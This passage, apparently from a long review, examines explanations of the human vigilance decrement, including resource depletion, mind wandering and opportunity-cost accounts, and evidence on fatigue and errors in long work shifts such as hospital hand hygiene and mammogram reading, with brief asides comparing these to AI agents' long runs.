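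So greater demand sometimes makes performance decline faster, most clearly when a second task needs the same kind of memory as the vigilance task, but this does not hold for harder tasks in general.

### The charge of circularity

These exceptions matter because explanations that appeal to a "resource" have long been criticised as circular. If the only evidence that a resource ran low is that the observer started to miss signals, then saying it ran low doesn't explain the misses. In 1984 the psychologist David Navon asked in the title of a paper whether resources were "a theoretical soup stone", meaning a concept that adds nothing to the explanations that use it. In the folk tale, a traveller claims to make soup from a stone, but the flavour comes from the vegetables and meat that the villagers add.

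Nobody has measured $R$ in the equation above, so a theorist can say that $u$ must have gone up when a harder task produces a steeper decline, and that the extra work may have drawn on a different store when it doesn't. The second explanation fits Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which people have separate resources for different senses, kinds of information and stages of processing. The idea is reasonable, and it explains why remembering positions interferes with watching positions. But if theorists can add a store after each awkward result, they can explain Desmond's finding with digits as easily as the opposite finding.

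Helton and Russell accept that resource theorists have been vague and haven't tested their theory strictly enough. As one remedy, they predicted in advance how well people would recover after several kinds of interruption, based on how much each one overlapped with the main task. The results came out in the predicted order. This is a real test of the theory because they judged the overlap from what the tasks required, not from the results, but it doesn't identify what recovers.

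The other remedy is to identify the resource as a physical quantity, which could be the brain's energy supply. Neurons run mainly on glucose from the blood. When they need more than the blood can deliver, they can draw on glycogen, a form of sugar stored in neighbouring cells called astrocytes. Guidetti and colleagues propose that this glycogen is the limited resource, and that the brain uses it faster during a watch when items come faster. Glycogen has the right properties because it is finite and the body can rebuild it.

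The evidence that glycogen runs low during a vigilance task is mostly indirect. The blood-flow results don't measure it. In their 2025 review, Hemmerich and colleagues note reports that low blood sugar has no effect on sustained attention, which is surprising if fuel is the limit. Glycogen might make up for the missing glucose, but this makes the theory harder to test, because performance could then fall or hold steady when glucose drops. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to establish whether glucose or glycogen plays a causal role.

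A different proposal is that hard mental work causes a substance to build up in the brain. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had people do hard or easy versions of mental tasks for more than six hours. Using magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the concentration of chemicals in living tissue, they found that glutamate had built up in the lateral prefrontal cortex of the people who did the hard tasks. Glutamate carries signals between neurons, but too much of it can do harm. The people who did the hard tasks also came to prefer rewards that took less effort or came sooner.

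The researchers measured the chemical separately from the behaviour, which answers the charge of circularity. But their study differs greatly from Mackworth's clock test. It lasted most of a working day, whereas the vigilance decrement can appear within minutes, and the main change was in people's choices rather than their ability to detect signals.

Some researchers think the feeling of effort is part of a mechanism that protects the brain by limiting prolonged high activity before it does damage. If so, tired people may be holding back capacity they still have. That seems closer to easing off to avoid harm than to running out of a resource, so it blurs the line between the resource view and its rivals.

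### The warning from ego depletion

Psychologists have already had trouble with one theory of a limited mental resource, called ego depletion. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that all acts of self-control draw on a single supply, so that resisting chocolates leaves people with less willpower for a difficult puzzle. Many experiments seemed to confirm this, and a 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is large enough to matter in everyday life.

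The ego-depletion effect, in which exerting self-control makes people worse at later tasks that require it, mostly disappeared when many laboratories ran the experiments together with methods and analyses fixed in advance. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.15. Critics objected to the choice of task, so *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) used two other procedures, in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people, and found an effect of 0.06. If that is the true size, a typical person who hasn't exerted self-control beforehand would do better than about 52 percent of those who have.

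Some critics have treated the two theories as one, but Helton and Russell object that resource theorists never claimed that vigilance uses up a general supply of willpower. The replications don't settle whether the vigilance theory is wrong too, because they tested whether a fairly short effortful task makes people worse at a different task afterwards. Vigilance researchers study a decline within one task, and the evidence for that decline doesn't depend on a few fragile experiments. Someone who believes in specific resources also wouldn't expect much to carry over between tasks that have little in common.

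The replications do count against any version in which all mental effort uses up one shared resource. They also show that many positive studies can be weak evidence for a theory. The blood-flow experiments came largely from one group of collaborators, before preregistration became common in psychology. The case for a limited resource would be much stronger if independent laboratories replicated the cueing experiment with the analysis fixed beforehand.

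### What a store would have to do

To decline in the way the depletion account describes, another system would need a store, or some equivalent, that shrinks with use. The limit could come from fuel running down or a waste product building up, as long as continued work brings it closer. The amount left must also affect performance, so that topping up the store mid-task, with everything else unchanged, would improve the work. Finally, the store must refill when the system rests.

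A laptop that slows down to save power when its battery is low meets all of these conditions, if it stays plugged in while nobody is using it. A laptop that slows down because its disk is nearly full also gets worse with use, and its speed over a working day might follow much the same curve. But it doesn't meet all of the conditions, because leaving it alone overnight won't free any space unless someone deletes files.

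## The view that attention drifts or effort is withdrawn

People could also miss signals because they give less of their capacity to the watch as time passes, even if that capacity stays the same. Psychologists have explained this shift in three ways. According to the mindlessness account, a form of the underload view, monotony makes responding automatic, and people carry on with the task without thinking about it. According to resource-control theory, the amount of attention stays constant, but people's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to daydreams. According to the opportunity-cost account, the usual name for the effort-weighing view, people keep their ability but move their effort elsewhere.

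### Automatic responding

Someone who peels vegetables, then throws them away and keeps the peelings, has carried out a routine without paying attention to it. Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997), in *Oops!*, wanted a laboratory test that would produce the same kind of slip. In an ordinary vigilance test, people respond only to the rare signals, which the researchers thought soon becomes too automatic to reveal small failures of attention. They therefore reversed the task, so that people responded to everything except the rare signals.

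In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), digits from 1 to 9 appear one at a time, and people press a key for every digit except 3. Each digit stays on the screen for 250 milliseconds, then a ring with a cross in it covers the same spot for 900 milliseconds before the next digit appears. The digits vary in size, so people have to read them rather than look for a familiar shape. The task shows 225 digits in 4.3 minutes, and 25 of them are 3s. Pressing soon becomes a rhythm, and people have to notice each 3 in time to hold back a press they were about to make. One group of 25 healthy people averaged between four and five wrong presses.

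People sped up just before these errors. Robertson and colleagues concluded that people had drifted from controlled to automatic responding, anticipating the next digit and pressing before they had judged it. Healthy people who made more errors also reported more slips in everyday life (a correlation of 0.27), and their relatives or friends reported more such slips too (0.29). A conventional test of the same length and pace showed no such correlation.

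The instructions gave speed and accuracy equal importance, which left people to choose their own pace, and this could also explain the speeding up. Someone who needed 400 milliseconds to recognise a 3 and call off the press would catch nearly every 3 if they usually pressed after 450 milliseconds, but would miss many if they usually pressed after 350, even with their full attention on the digits. Critics of the test therefore see its errors as a trade of accuracy for speed, and they too would expect quick presses before an error.

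Robertson and colleagues conceded that it is hard to tell from the test alone whether someone stopped attending or is just bad at holding back a response. They relied on outside evidence, mainly that SART scores were related to other tests of sustained attention but not to tests of other kinds of attention. Manly, Robertson and colleagues (1999) continued to study the test as a measure of sustained attention in *The absent mind*. None of this rules out that people trade accuracy for speed, since hasty people may well have more everyday slips. Reports of mind wandering are better evidence of inattention. *Relationships between mind wandering and attentional control abilities* (2015) cites several studies in which mind wandering was associated with more errors on the rare digits, and someone who is only pressing fast has no particular reason to report daydreaming. Some errors probably come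 from inattention and others from haste, so the error count alone is a poor measure of either.

The test is also too short to provide much evidence about the vigilance decrement. It shows that people can slip into automatic responding within minutes, but this would explain a decline only if they did so more and more as the watch went on.

Automatic responding also differs from the automatic detection that removed the decrement in Fisk and Schneider's experiment. On the mindlessness account, observers come to respond automatically to non-signals. At Mackworth's clock, the correct response to a single jump is to do nothing, so a mindless observer would also do nothing after a double jump.

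### Mind wandering and control

Researchers often measure mind wandering with thought probes, interrupting the task from time to time to ask people whether they were just thinking about it or about something else. People's minds wander more during easy tasks than hard ones. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people report being off task more often as a session goes on, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* links this increase to the vigilance decrement.

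Stray thoughts can be a sign that a task demands too much, as well as too little. *Subjective experience and the attentional lapse* distinguishes between thinking about something unrelated during the SART and being preoccupied with one's own performance. This preoccupation seems to come from finding the task too demanding and trying to cope with it. A probe that records both experiences as "off task" would mix up underload and overload.

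Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who also questioned whether sensitivity really falls, put mind wandering at the centre of their theory in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They suppose that mind wandering is people's default state and constantly pulls at their attention. Because it uses the same attention as the task, people need executive control to keep the task's goal in mind and avoid daydreaming. This control weakens as the watch goes on, although the total amount of attention doesn't change.

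The difference from depletion is easier to see in symbols. Let $A$ be a person's total attention and $s$ the share of it that goes to the task. Then

$$\text{task} = sA, \qquad \text{mind wandering} = (1 - s)A$$

On the depletion account, total attention ($A$) falls, while on resource-control theory, the share of it given to the task ($s$) falls. Either would hurt performance, but if only $A$ fell, people would also have less attention for daydreams. An increase in mind wandering therefore suggests that $s$ has fallen. This argument isn't conclusive, because probes measure how often people are off task, not how much attention their daydreams take up. People may also start to daydream because they are already doing badly.

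It is less clear why control should weaken. In Hemmerich and colleagues' summary of the theory, people adopt less effortful ways of doing the task as they adjust to how rare the signals are, but Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* (Haubert, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) says that control deteriorates because exerting it takes effort. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) treats the theory as a variant of the opportunity-cost account, in which people learn to relax control in favour of a state they prefer. If Haubert and colleagues are right, the theory still relies on depletion, but of the control of attention rather than attention itself.

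### A direct test of resource-control theory

If the theory is right, control should weaken during a vigil, and people whose control weakens most should have the largest decrements. Two early attempts to test this found no support for it. Zholdassova and colleagues saw no loss of control over time, but they used a task on which people usually improve with practice, so there may have been no decrement to explain. Satterfield and colleagues tired people's executive control before a vigil and found that these people did no worse over time than people who started fresh.

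Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, measured the declines in vigilance and executive control in the same session. They reanalysed data from 617 people, keeping 589, on the three-task version of the arrow test described earlier. The test ran for 33 minutes without a pause. On 60 percent of trials, people reported which way the central arrow pointed. On half of these, the surrounding arrows pointed the other way, which makes people slower and less accurate. They used the size of this effect to measure executive control. Displaced arrows and countdowns each made up 20 percent of trials.

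Conflicting arrows interfered more as the session went on, so control weakened while detections fell. Luna and colleagues then compared the third of people whose control had weakened most with the opposite third, whose control had held steady or improved. Detections fell more steeply in the group whose control had weakened, and the same pattern appeared in separate data from 340 people.

But the two declines were only weakly correlated, at -0.14, so differences in how much control people lost accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in how much their detections declined. Even people whose control hadn't weakened got worse at detecting signals. These results are hard to reconcile with a theory that weakening control is the main cause.

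Measurement error may have made the link look weaker than it is, because Luna and colleagues' estimates of each person's rate of change in control were unreliable. If both rates of change had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.47 would show up as 0.14. The researchers would also have put some people in the wrong group, so a few whose control seemed steady may have lost some of it. The study is therefore weak evidence both for and against the theory.

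The countdown results were inconsistent. In the main data, people whose control had held steady seemed to slow down more, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. In the second data set, people whose control had weakened became more variable and had more lapses. The data came from earlier studies that hadn't measured mind wandering, which is supposed to link weaker control to missed signals. Nobody had manipulated control either, so something else could have caused both control and performance to decline.

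### Effort as a comparison

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, explain the decline without assuming that anything runs out or weakens. Some mental processes, especially those involved in executive control, can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them to watch a dial means not using them for something else, and the value of the next-best use is the opportunity cost of watching. Kurzban and colleagues propose that people experience the comparison between these uses as a feeling of effort, which motivates them to put less into the current task, so their performance falls.

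*Feeling the force* explains that, on this account, people on watch can daydream at any time by taking some of their attention off the task, and doing so brings an instant reward. If the payment for the watch is fixed, the balance between effort and reward gets worse the longer people work. They feel more tired and eventually withdraw effort.

People rate dull vigilance tasks as hard work. The mindlessness account doesn't explain this well, because a task done on autopilot should feel easy. On the opportunity-cost account, the task feels effortful because almost anything else would be a better use of the mind.

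Like the resource view, this account can be accused of circularity. Researchers can't easily measure what a daydream is worth to someone, so they could explain any decline afterwards by saying the alternatives had become more attractive. To test the account, they have to change what people gain or lose by staying on task and predict what will happen.

### Raising the stakes

In an earlier study, Esterman's group found that monetary rewards improved people's overall performance on a sustained attention task, but performance declined just as fast. This seemed to support the depletion view, with motivation setting the level of performance and a dwindling resource causing the decline. The researchers then noticed that participants had been earning the money gradually, so the amount left to win shrank as the task went on, and they might have eased off for that reason.

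Their 2016 experiments compared two kinds of incentive. People watched photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds and pressed a key for city scenes but not for mountains, which made up 10 percent of the pictures. Each person started with $18. In the small-loss version, each wrong press on a mountain cost 25 cents, so after five minutes only about half of the money was still at stake. In the large-loss version, a wrong press on one mountain, marked by a green border, would cost the whole $18. The researchers said this picture could appear at any time, though it always appeared after ten minutes.

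Four groups of 18 people (17 in Experiment 1b after one exclusion) each did two sessions. The table shows the average change per minute in sensitivity, $d'$, over the ten minutes the researchers analysed.

| Experiment | First session | Change in $d'$ per minute | Second session | Change in $d'$ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | -0.08 | Large loss | -0.01 |
| 1b | Large loss | -0.11 | Small losses | -0.07 |
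| 2 | No money | -0.11 | Large loss | 0.00 |
| 3 | Large loss | -0.03 | Large loss | +0.02 |

The three groups that did the large-loss version second had no reliable decline. Practice alone can't explain this, because the group that did the small-loss version second still got worse. The threat of a large loss wasn't always enough by itself either, because when it came in the first session, performance fell steeply in one group, though not reliably in another. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task may use up resources by putting more demand on working memory than a practised one does. They also suggest that people may need some experience of a task before they can judge how much effort it deserves, which fits the opportunity-cost account.

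Esterman and colleagues designed the large-loss version to keep the stakes constant, but the stakes may have grown. The session lasted 12 minutes and contained about 90 mountains. If people knew roughly how long it would last and thought any mountain could be the costly one, the first had a 1 in 90 chance of costing them $18, or 20 cents on average. After eight minutes about 30 mountains were left, so the average risk for the next one was 60 cents. In the small-loss version, the risk stayed at 25 cents a mountain. The results still show that people could keep up their performance for ten minutes when they had enough reason to, but the growing incentive might have hidden a real loss of capacity.

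Rewards can also help people who have been working for much longer. Esterman and colleagues describe a study in which Hopstaken and colleagues kept people at a task for two hours. Their performance fell, and their pupils widened less in response to the stimuli, a sign of lower arousal. When the researchers offered an incentive, both performance and pupil response recovered. In a similar study by Reteig and colleagues, an unexpected payment after an hour reversed only part of the decline, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that the improvement was brief.

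High stakes may explain why performance sometimes doesn't decline outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which the sensitivity of people reading mammograms didn't fall over time. They suggest that the consequences of missing a cancer kept the readers motivated. But reading mammograms differs from watching a clock in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

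### Setting the accounts against depletion

Only the effort-based accounts clearly predict that people will recover when offered money but no rest. Esterman and colleagues point out that, on the resource view, trying harder should if anything use up people's resources sooner. A depletion theorist can reply that people hold some resources in reserve and use them when offered a bonus. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind, in which the brain draws on its glycogen only when the task seems worth it. A reserve would also explain why the improvement can be partial and brief. But if people were holding back a reserve before the bonus, at least some of their misses came from withdrawn effort, which is most of the opportunity-cost account's claim.

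The depletion view better explains why people decline faster when a second task uses the same kind of memory as the vigilance task, as in the experiments by Caggiano and Parasuraman and by Helton and Russell. A second task should, if anything, reduce boredom, whatever kind of memory it uses. Kurzban and colleagues can explain why two tasks that use the same process interfere with each other, but would need a further reason why the interference grows over time.

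Changing a task's difficulty is a good way to test mindlessness against depletion. If monotony is the problem, performance should decline less when the task is more demanding or varied, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which it did. In other experiments, greater demand made the decline steeper, as depletion predicts. Changing the difficulty is much less useful for separating depletion from opportunity costs, because both accounts predict that harder tasks will feel worse and be harder to keep up. According to *Feeling the force*, a harder task also has a higher opportunity cost because it leaves less room for daydreaming.

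The benefit of rest is consistent with every account, because a break could restore resources, interrupt a routine, or give people time for some of the thinking that was distracting them from the vigilance task. Satterfield's result is hard to reconcile with two of the accounts. If executive control weakens with use, or if executive resources run down, people who had just been using them heavily should have declined faster. A resource theorist can say that the earlier task drew on different resources, but replies of this kind led to the charge that resource theory is circular.

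Brain recordings haven't settled the matter either. Haubert and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people who watched a simulated radar display for 40 minutes to spot two jets on a collision course. Between the first and last ten minutes, $d'$ fell from 3.88 to 3.22 and the response criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Under the formulas given earlier, these averages correspond to a fall in detections from about 96 to 88 percent, with false alarms staying at around 2 percent. Greater caution can't fully explain this fall, because on its own it would also have cut false alarms to well under 1 percent.

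A brain response called the P3b, which researchers associate with evaluating and categorising a stimulus, became smaller and later for the rare signals. It shrank more in people whose sensitivity fell more. An earlier response to the display, the N1, unexpectedly grew. So the decline seems to affect how people evaluate what they see more than whether the display registers. But a depleted resource, a daydream or a microlapse could each weaken that evaluation. Haubert and colleagues say that a daydream redirects people's thinking while a microlapse briefly interrupts it, but they expect both to have the same effect on performance.

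### Mixed accounts

Many researchers now combine these explanations. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists four limits on effortful work: the energy it takes, the appeal of easier and more pleasant tasks, bottlenecks in what people can process at once, and a gradual weakening of the brain's effort-related processing units with time on task. The first two are compatible because energy can be one of the costs people weigh. *When do we experience effort?* rejects the idea that the feeling of effort signals costs, but grants that such a signal could cover energy use or bodily damage as well as missed opportunities.

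Curley and colleagues describe a recent mixed account, the Hybrid Framework of Fatigue. People move between working at the task and a low-effort state that gives them relief from it, and each microlapse is a short period in the low-effort state. The desire for relief builds up over time. The framework also assumes an "effort monitor", an idea from the psychologist Robert Hockey. When performance drops below what the goal requires, the monitor triggers a choice between trying harder and accepting worse results. A reward would make people more likely to try harder, so their performance could recover for a while even though the desire for relief had been building since the start.

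Vigilance may also decline in more than one way, so an explanation of one decline needn't apply to another. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, which people need to decide whether something is a signal, from arousal vigilance, which they need to react quickly when no decision is involved. In the arrow test, the displaced arrow measures executive vigilance and the countdown measures arousal vigilance. Caffeine and electrical brain stimulation affect the two differently. The distinction could explain why Luna and colleagues found that control was consistently linked to detections but not to reaction times.

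A theory with several causes fits the conflicting results on difficulty and reward better than any single cause does, but it is harder to refute. If harder tasks can either speed up the decline by depleting people or slow it by engaging them, researchers must predict which effect will be stronger in a given task. They can't yet do this reliably, as the conflicting results with one, two and three tasks show.

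The accounts based on drift or withdrawn effort don't require a resource that shrinks with use. So if an agent's responses get shorter over a run, researchers could test for withdrawn effort much as they do in people, by raising the stakes late in the run and keeping everything else the same.

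## Fatigue and error over long working hours

Mackworth's longest watches lasted two hours. Nurses, truck drivers and junior doctors often work for twelve hours or more, sometimes through the night, and several studies have found more accidents or skipped safety steps late in their shifts. This could be the vigilance decrement over a longer period, but a long shift changes at least four things at once.

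Time on task resets after each break, while time awake keeps rising until people sleep. The body clock also makes people sleepiest in the early hours of the morning, even if they have slept well. People who sleep too little for several days build up a sleep debt.

A nurse at six in the morning, near the end of her third night shift in a row, might have been awake for sixteen hours and slept badly for two days, with her body clock near its low point. If she has just come back from a break, her time on task is almost zero. The vigilance decrement is then a less likely explanation for misreading a drug label than her hours awake, the time of day or her lost sleep.

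These causes are hard to separate in data from real jobs. If people always get up at six and start work at seven, their hours at work, their hours awake and the time of day all increase together, and researchers cannot use any statistical method to tell which of them causes the errors. They have to find people who start at different times, or compare the same hour across several shifts.

AI agents don't sleep and have no body clock, so only time on task has an obvious counterpart in an agent's run. If workers make errors late in a shift mainly because they have lost sleep, those errors do little to explain why agents get worse over long runs.

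### Passive, active and sleep-related fatigue

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) divides fatigue into three kinds, using driving as its main example. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, as when a driver monitors a car that steers itself. Active fatigue comes from sustained mental effort, such as driving for hours in heavy traffic. Sleep-related fatigue comes from lost sleep, long hours awake and the body clock. The first two correspond to the underload and depletion accounts, so supporters of those accounts may partly be describing different conditions.

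In one simulator study, people monitored a car that controlled its own speed and steering. Their pupils gradually shrank, they responded more slowly to sounds, and by the end they reported more mind wandering. In another study, drivers who steered for themselves earned rewards for driving well. They took longer to feel tired and had fewer accidents.

Chong and Baldwin trace passive fatigue to the locus coeruleus, a part of the brainstem that supplies almost all of the cortex's norepinephrine. It receives signals from brain areas that weigh the costs and benefits of a task. A moderate baseline firing rate keeps attention on the task, while a rate that is too high or too low makes people distractible. As the rewards of a task lose their appeal, the baseline rises and people start looking for something better to do. This could be the biological basis of the opportunity-cost account, but it doesn't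 fit the simulator study well, because the drivers' pupils shrank and small pupils usually indicate a low baseline.

Chong and Baldwin doubt that active fatigue comes from a resource running out. The brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate whether people are working or resting, and a task changes local blood flow by 5 percent at most. They suggest instead that connections between neurons strengthen throughout the day and that this load builds up until sleep reduces it. This may help explain why people perform worse at the end of a long day, but it is harder to apply to Mackworth's observers, who recovered in half an hour without sleeping.

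### How lost sleep affects attention

The standard test of sleep loss is the psychomotor vigilance task, which David Dinges and John Powell introduced in 1985. For ten minutes, people watch a display and press a button as soon as a counter starts running. The counter starts at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Rested adults usually take about a quarter of a second to respond, and researchers count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. People don't have to tell signals from non-signals and have almost nothing to learn, so changes in their scores mostly reflect how alert they are.

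In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues used the test in an experiment with 48 healthy adults, some of whom spent only four or six hours a night in bed for two weeks. These people lapsed more often as the days passed. By the end, they were doing as badly as others who had gone without sleep for one or two nights, but they were largely unaware of how much they had declined.

Sleep loss also makes people's performance decline faster during the ten-minute test. So when a worker's performance falls between breaks, part of the cause may be poor sleep the night before, not just time on task.

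Tired people can also persist with a plan that has stopped working. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne reported in 1999 that people who had missed a night's sleep did as well as usual on a test of critical reasoning, but struggled in a business game because they kept using strategies that no longer worked. People can make this kind of error without losing sleep. In a 2003 study by Dimitri van der Linden and colleagues, people who had spent two hours on demanding mental work were more likely to keep sorting cards by a rule after it had changed.

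### Accidents and the length of the shift

In 2003, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker combined published studies of shift workers to produce the best-known estimates of accident risk. The table gives figures from their work, as reported in *Modelling the Relationship between the Nature of Work Factors and Driving Performance*.

| Comparison | Increase in accident risk |
|---|---|
| Afternoon or evening shift, against morning shift | 18% |
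| Night shift, against morning shift | 30% |
| Fourth day shift in a row, against the first | 17% |
| Fourth night shift in a row, against the first | 36% |
| 10-hour shift, against 8-hour shift | 13% |
| 12-hour shift, against 8-hour shift | 27% |

The figures for successive shifts are the most useful for separating the causes. The first and fourth night shifts cover the same hours, and time on task starts from zero in both, so whatever makes the fourth riskier must carry over from earlier shifts. Sleep debt is the obvious candidate, especially since the increase is larger for night workers, who sleep during the day. The evidence is thin, though. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* cites a review of only five studies for its figures on successive day shifts.

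Earlier reviews also concluded that the risk climbs steeply after the ninth hour of work. Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, object that these reviews relied largely on the same few studies, some of which had no peer review or statistical analysis. With stricter criteria they found 22 usable studies, none randomised. They saw no clear increase in accidents, injuries and near misses among people who worked more than 8 hours a day. Among people who worked more than 12 hours, the risk was 24 percent higher in the three studies with a lower risk of bias (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 40 percent). The average over all eight studies of workdays this long was the same but much less certain, and Matre and colleagues rate the evidence as low in certainty.

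American medical interns were 61 percent more likely to cut themselves or prick themselves with a needle when working more than 20 hours than when working less than 12. After shifts of 24 hours or more, their risk of a car crash more than doubled.

In the laboratory, almost all of the vigilance decrement occurs within 35 minutes, and a break reverses it. If it caused most accidents at work, the risk should rise soon after each break and drop after the next. An increase that appears only on very long shifts fits lack of sleep better. But Folkard and Tucker also reported that risk rises roughly in a straight line over about two hours of continuous work, which is some evidence of the shorter cycle.

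*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compares the days on which hospital employees were injured with other days in the same people's schedules, so its results can't be explained by careless people working longer shifts. The odds of injury were 23 percent higher on shifts of 12 hours or more. But a 12-hour shift gives people 50 percent more time to get hurt than an 8-hour one, so this doesn't show that the later hours are more dangerous than the earlier ones. Night shifts carried no extra risk, perhaps because there is less to do while patients sleep. The odds were 33 percent higher for people who had worked a night shift the day before, which suggests that lost sleep contributes to injuries.

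### Fewer checks

Accidents are rare, so it takes a great deal of data to see how the risk changes from hour to hour. Hand washing in hospitals provides far more data. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 13.7 million occasions on which 4,157 staff in 35 hospitals should have cleaned their hands. Radio badges recorded whether each person did so on entering and leaving a patient's room, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal.

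Staff compliance with hand-cleaning rules fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports a drop from about 43 percent in the first hour to 35 percent in the last. The decline was steeper on busier shifts. Compliance was higher after a longer break between shifts, particularly among staff who had worked many hours in the previous week. Staff knew they were supposed to clean their hands and didn't have to detect a hard-to-see signal, but they skipped the step more often as the shift went on.

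Dai and colleagues expected this pattern because they thought work tires people out, but workload could also explain it. *Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates*, by Moore, Arbogast and colleagues, separates day shifts from night shifts in records of 243 million occasions for hand cleaning at ten hospitals. During the day, the hand-cleaning rate fell from 50 percent just before the shift began to 38 percent at about 5 p.m. During the night it rose, even though staff had been awake for longer and their body clocks were near the low point. Over the same night hours, the number of occasions fell from about 150 per hospital unit per hour to about 50.

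Fatigue alone can't explain an improvement through the night. But Moore and colleagues counted everyone who entered or left a room, including visitors, who may clean their hands less often than staff and come mostly during the day. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they also didn't follow individuals. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* describes another set of hospital data, in which compliance stayed level until there were about 30 occasions for hand cleaning an hour and then fell. Being busy clearly matters, and the benefit of time off in Dai and colleagues' data suggests that tiredness does too, though nobody assigned staff to longer or shorter breaks at random.

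### When the order of cases imitates fatigue

A 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues shows how the effect of the order of work can look like fatigue. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose days were split into three sessions by two food breaks. At the start of each session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time. This fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges until they default to the easiest answer, which is to leave the prisoner where he is.

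This would be a much larger effect than any decrement described so far, but that depends on the cases being heard in an order unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard asked people involved in the hearings and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually left each prison's prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

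Andreas Glöckner pointed out another problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones about 5.2. A judge who doesn't want to run into lunch might avoid starting a case that looks long, and the prisoner is more likely to win those cases. In Glöckner's simulations, this planning produced much of the drop in favourable rulings without any fatigue. The judges may still have been tired, but the data can't show how much that affected their rulings. To find out, researchers would need to vary the order of the cases.

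### Searching for cancers

Researchers tested the effect of reading order in English breast screening. Two specialists check every woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35, and they normally go through a batch in the same order. If both become less vigilant towards the end, they will tend to miss the same cancers. Having one of them work backwards should help, because each woman near either end of the batch would have one reader who was still fresh.

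Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers find more cancers when they read a batch of mammograms in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres, and software randomly assigned each batch to the same order or opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women with opposite orders and 0.87 percent with the same order. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, but the confidence interval for the difference (-0.02 to 0.04 points) excludes a benefit of that size. At 30 centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where they couldn't.

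The likely reason is that there was hardly any decrement to counteract. In an unplanned analysis, individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman in a batch as in the first. But the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4 percent at the start of a batch to 4.6 percent by the 40th woman.

Batches of this size take only 20 to 30 minutes, so a decline might have needed longer to appear. But many readers went through several batches without a break of at least 20 minutes. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's records to follow these readers through as many as 200 women, which took most of them more than two hours. After adjustment for the women's age and screening history, the recall rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. Readers also got faster,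 taking 74 seconds per woman at the start and 55 by the end. Cancer detection did not fall significantly.

The order of the cases can't explain these changes, because recall rates and reading times also fell for readers who went through the batches backwards. The changes also didn't come from faster readers choosing to work longer, since the pattern was the same in sessions of every length.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers get more accurate as they work and should be free to work long, uninterrupted sessions. The improvement in accuracy is well supported for false alarms, but the evidence leaves more room for doubt about missed cancers. They estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five women read, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, the odds would change by a factor of $0.998^{40}$, or about 0.92.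 That is an 8 percent fall, with an interval from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small decline in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases after a break, radiologists' detection rate fell by about 5 percent and their false alarms by 19 percent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat this as partly conflicting with their own result, but they also estimated a fall of about 4 percent over 100 women. The two studies may have measured the same small effect, though it was statistically significant only in the Norwegian one. Neither is conclusive, since the Norwegian radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

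In both countries, readers seem to have become stricter about what counted as suspicious. This shift is also the most consistent laboratory finding. In England, readers start out recalling women on slight suspicion, and only about one in five of those recalled has cancer. Becoming stricter therefore mostly meant recalling fewer healthy women, and readers missed few additional cancers, if any. A break partly reverses the shift, so readers raise more false alarms just after resting.

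### The decrement in other real jobs

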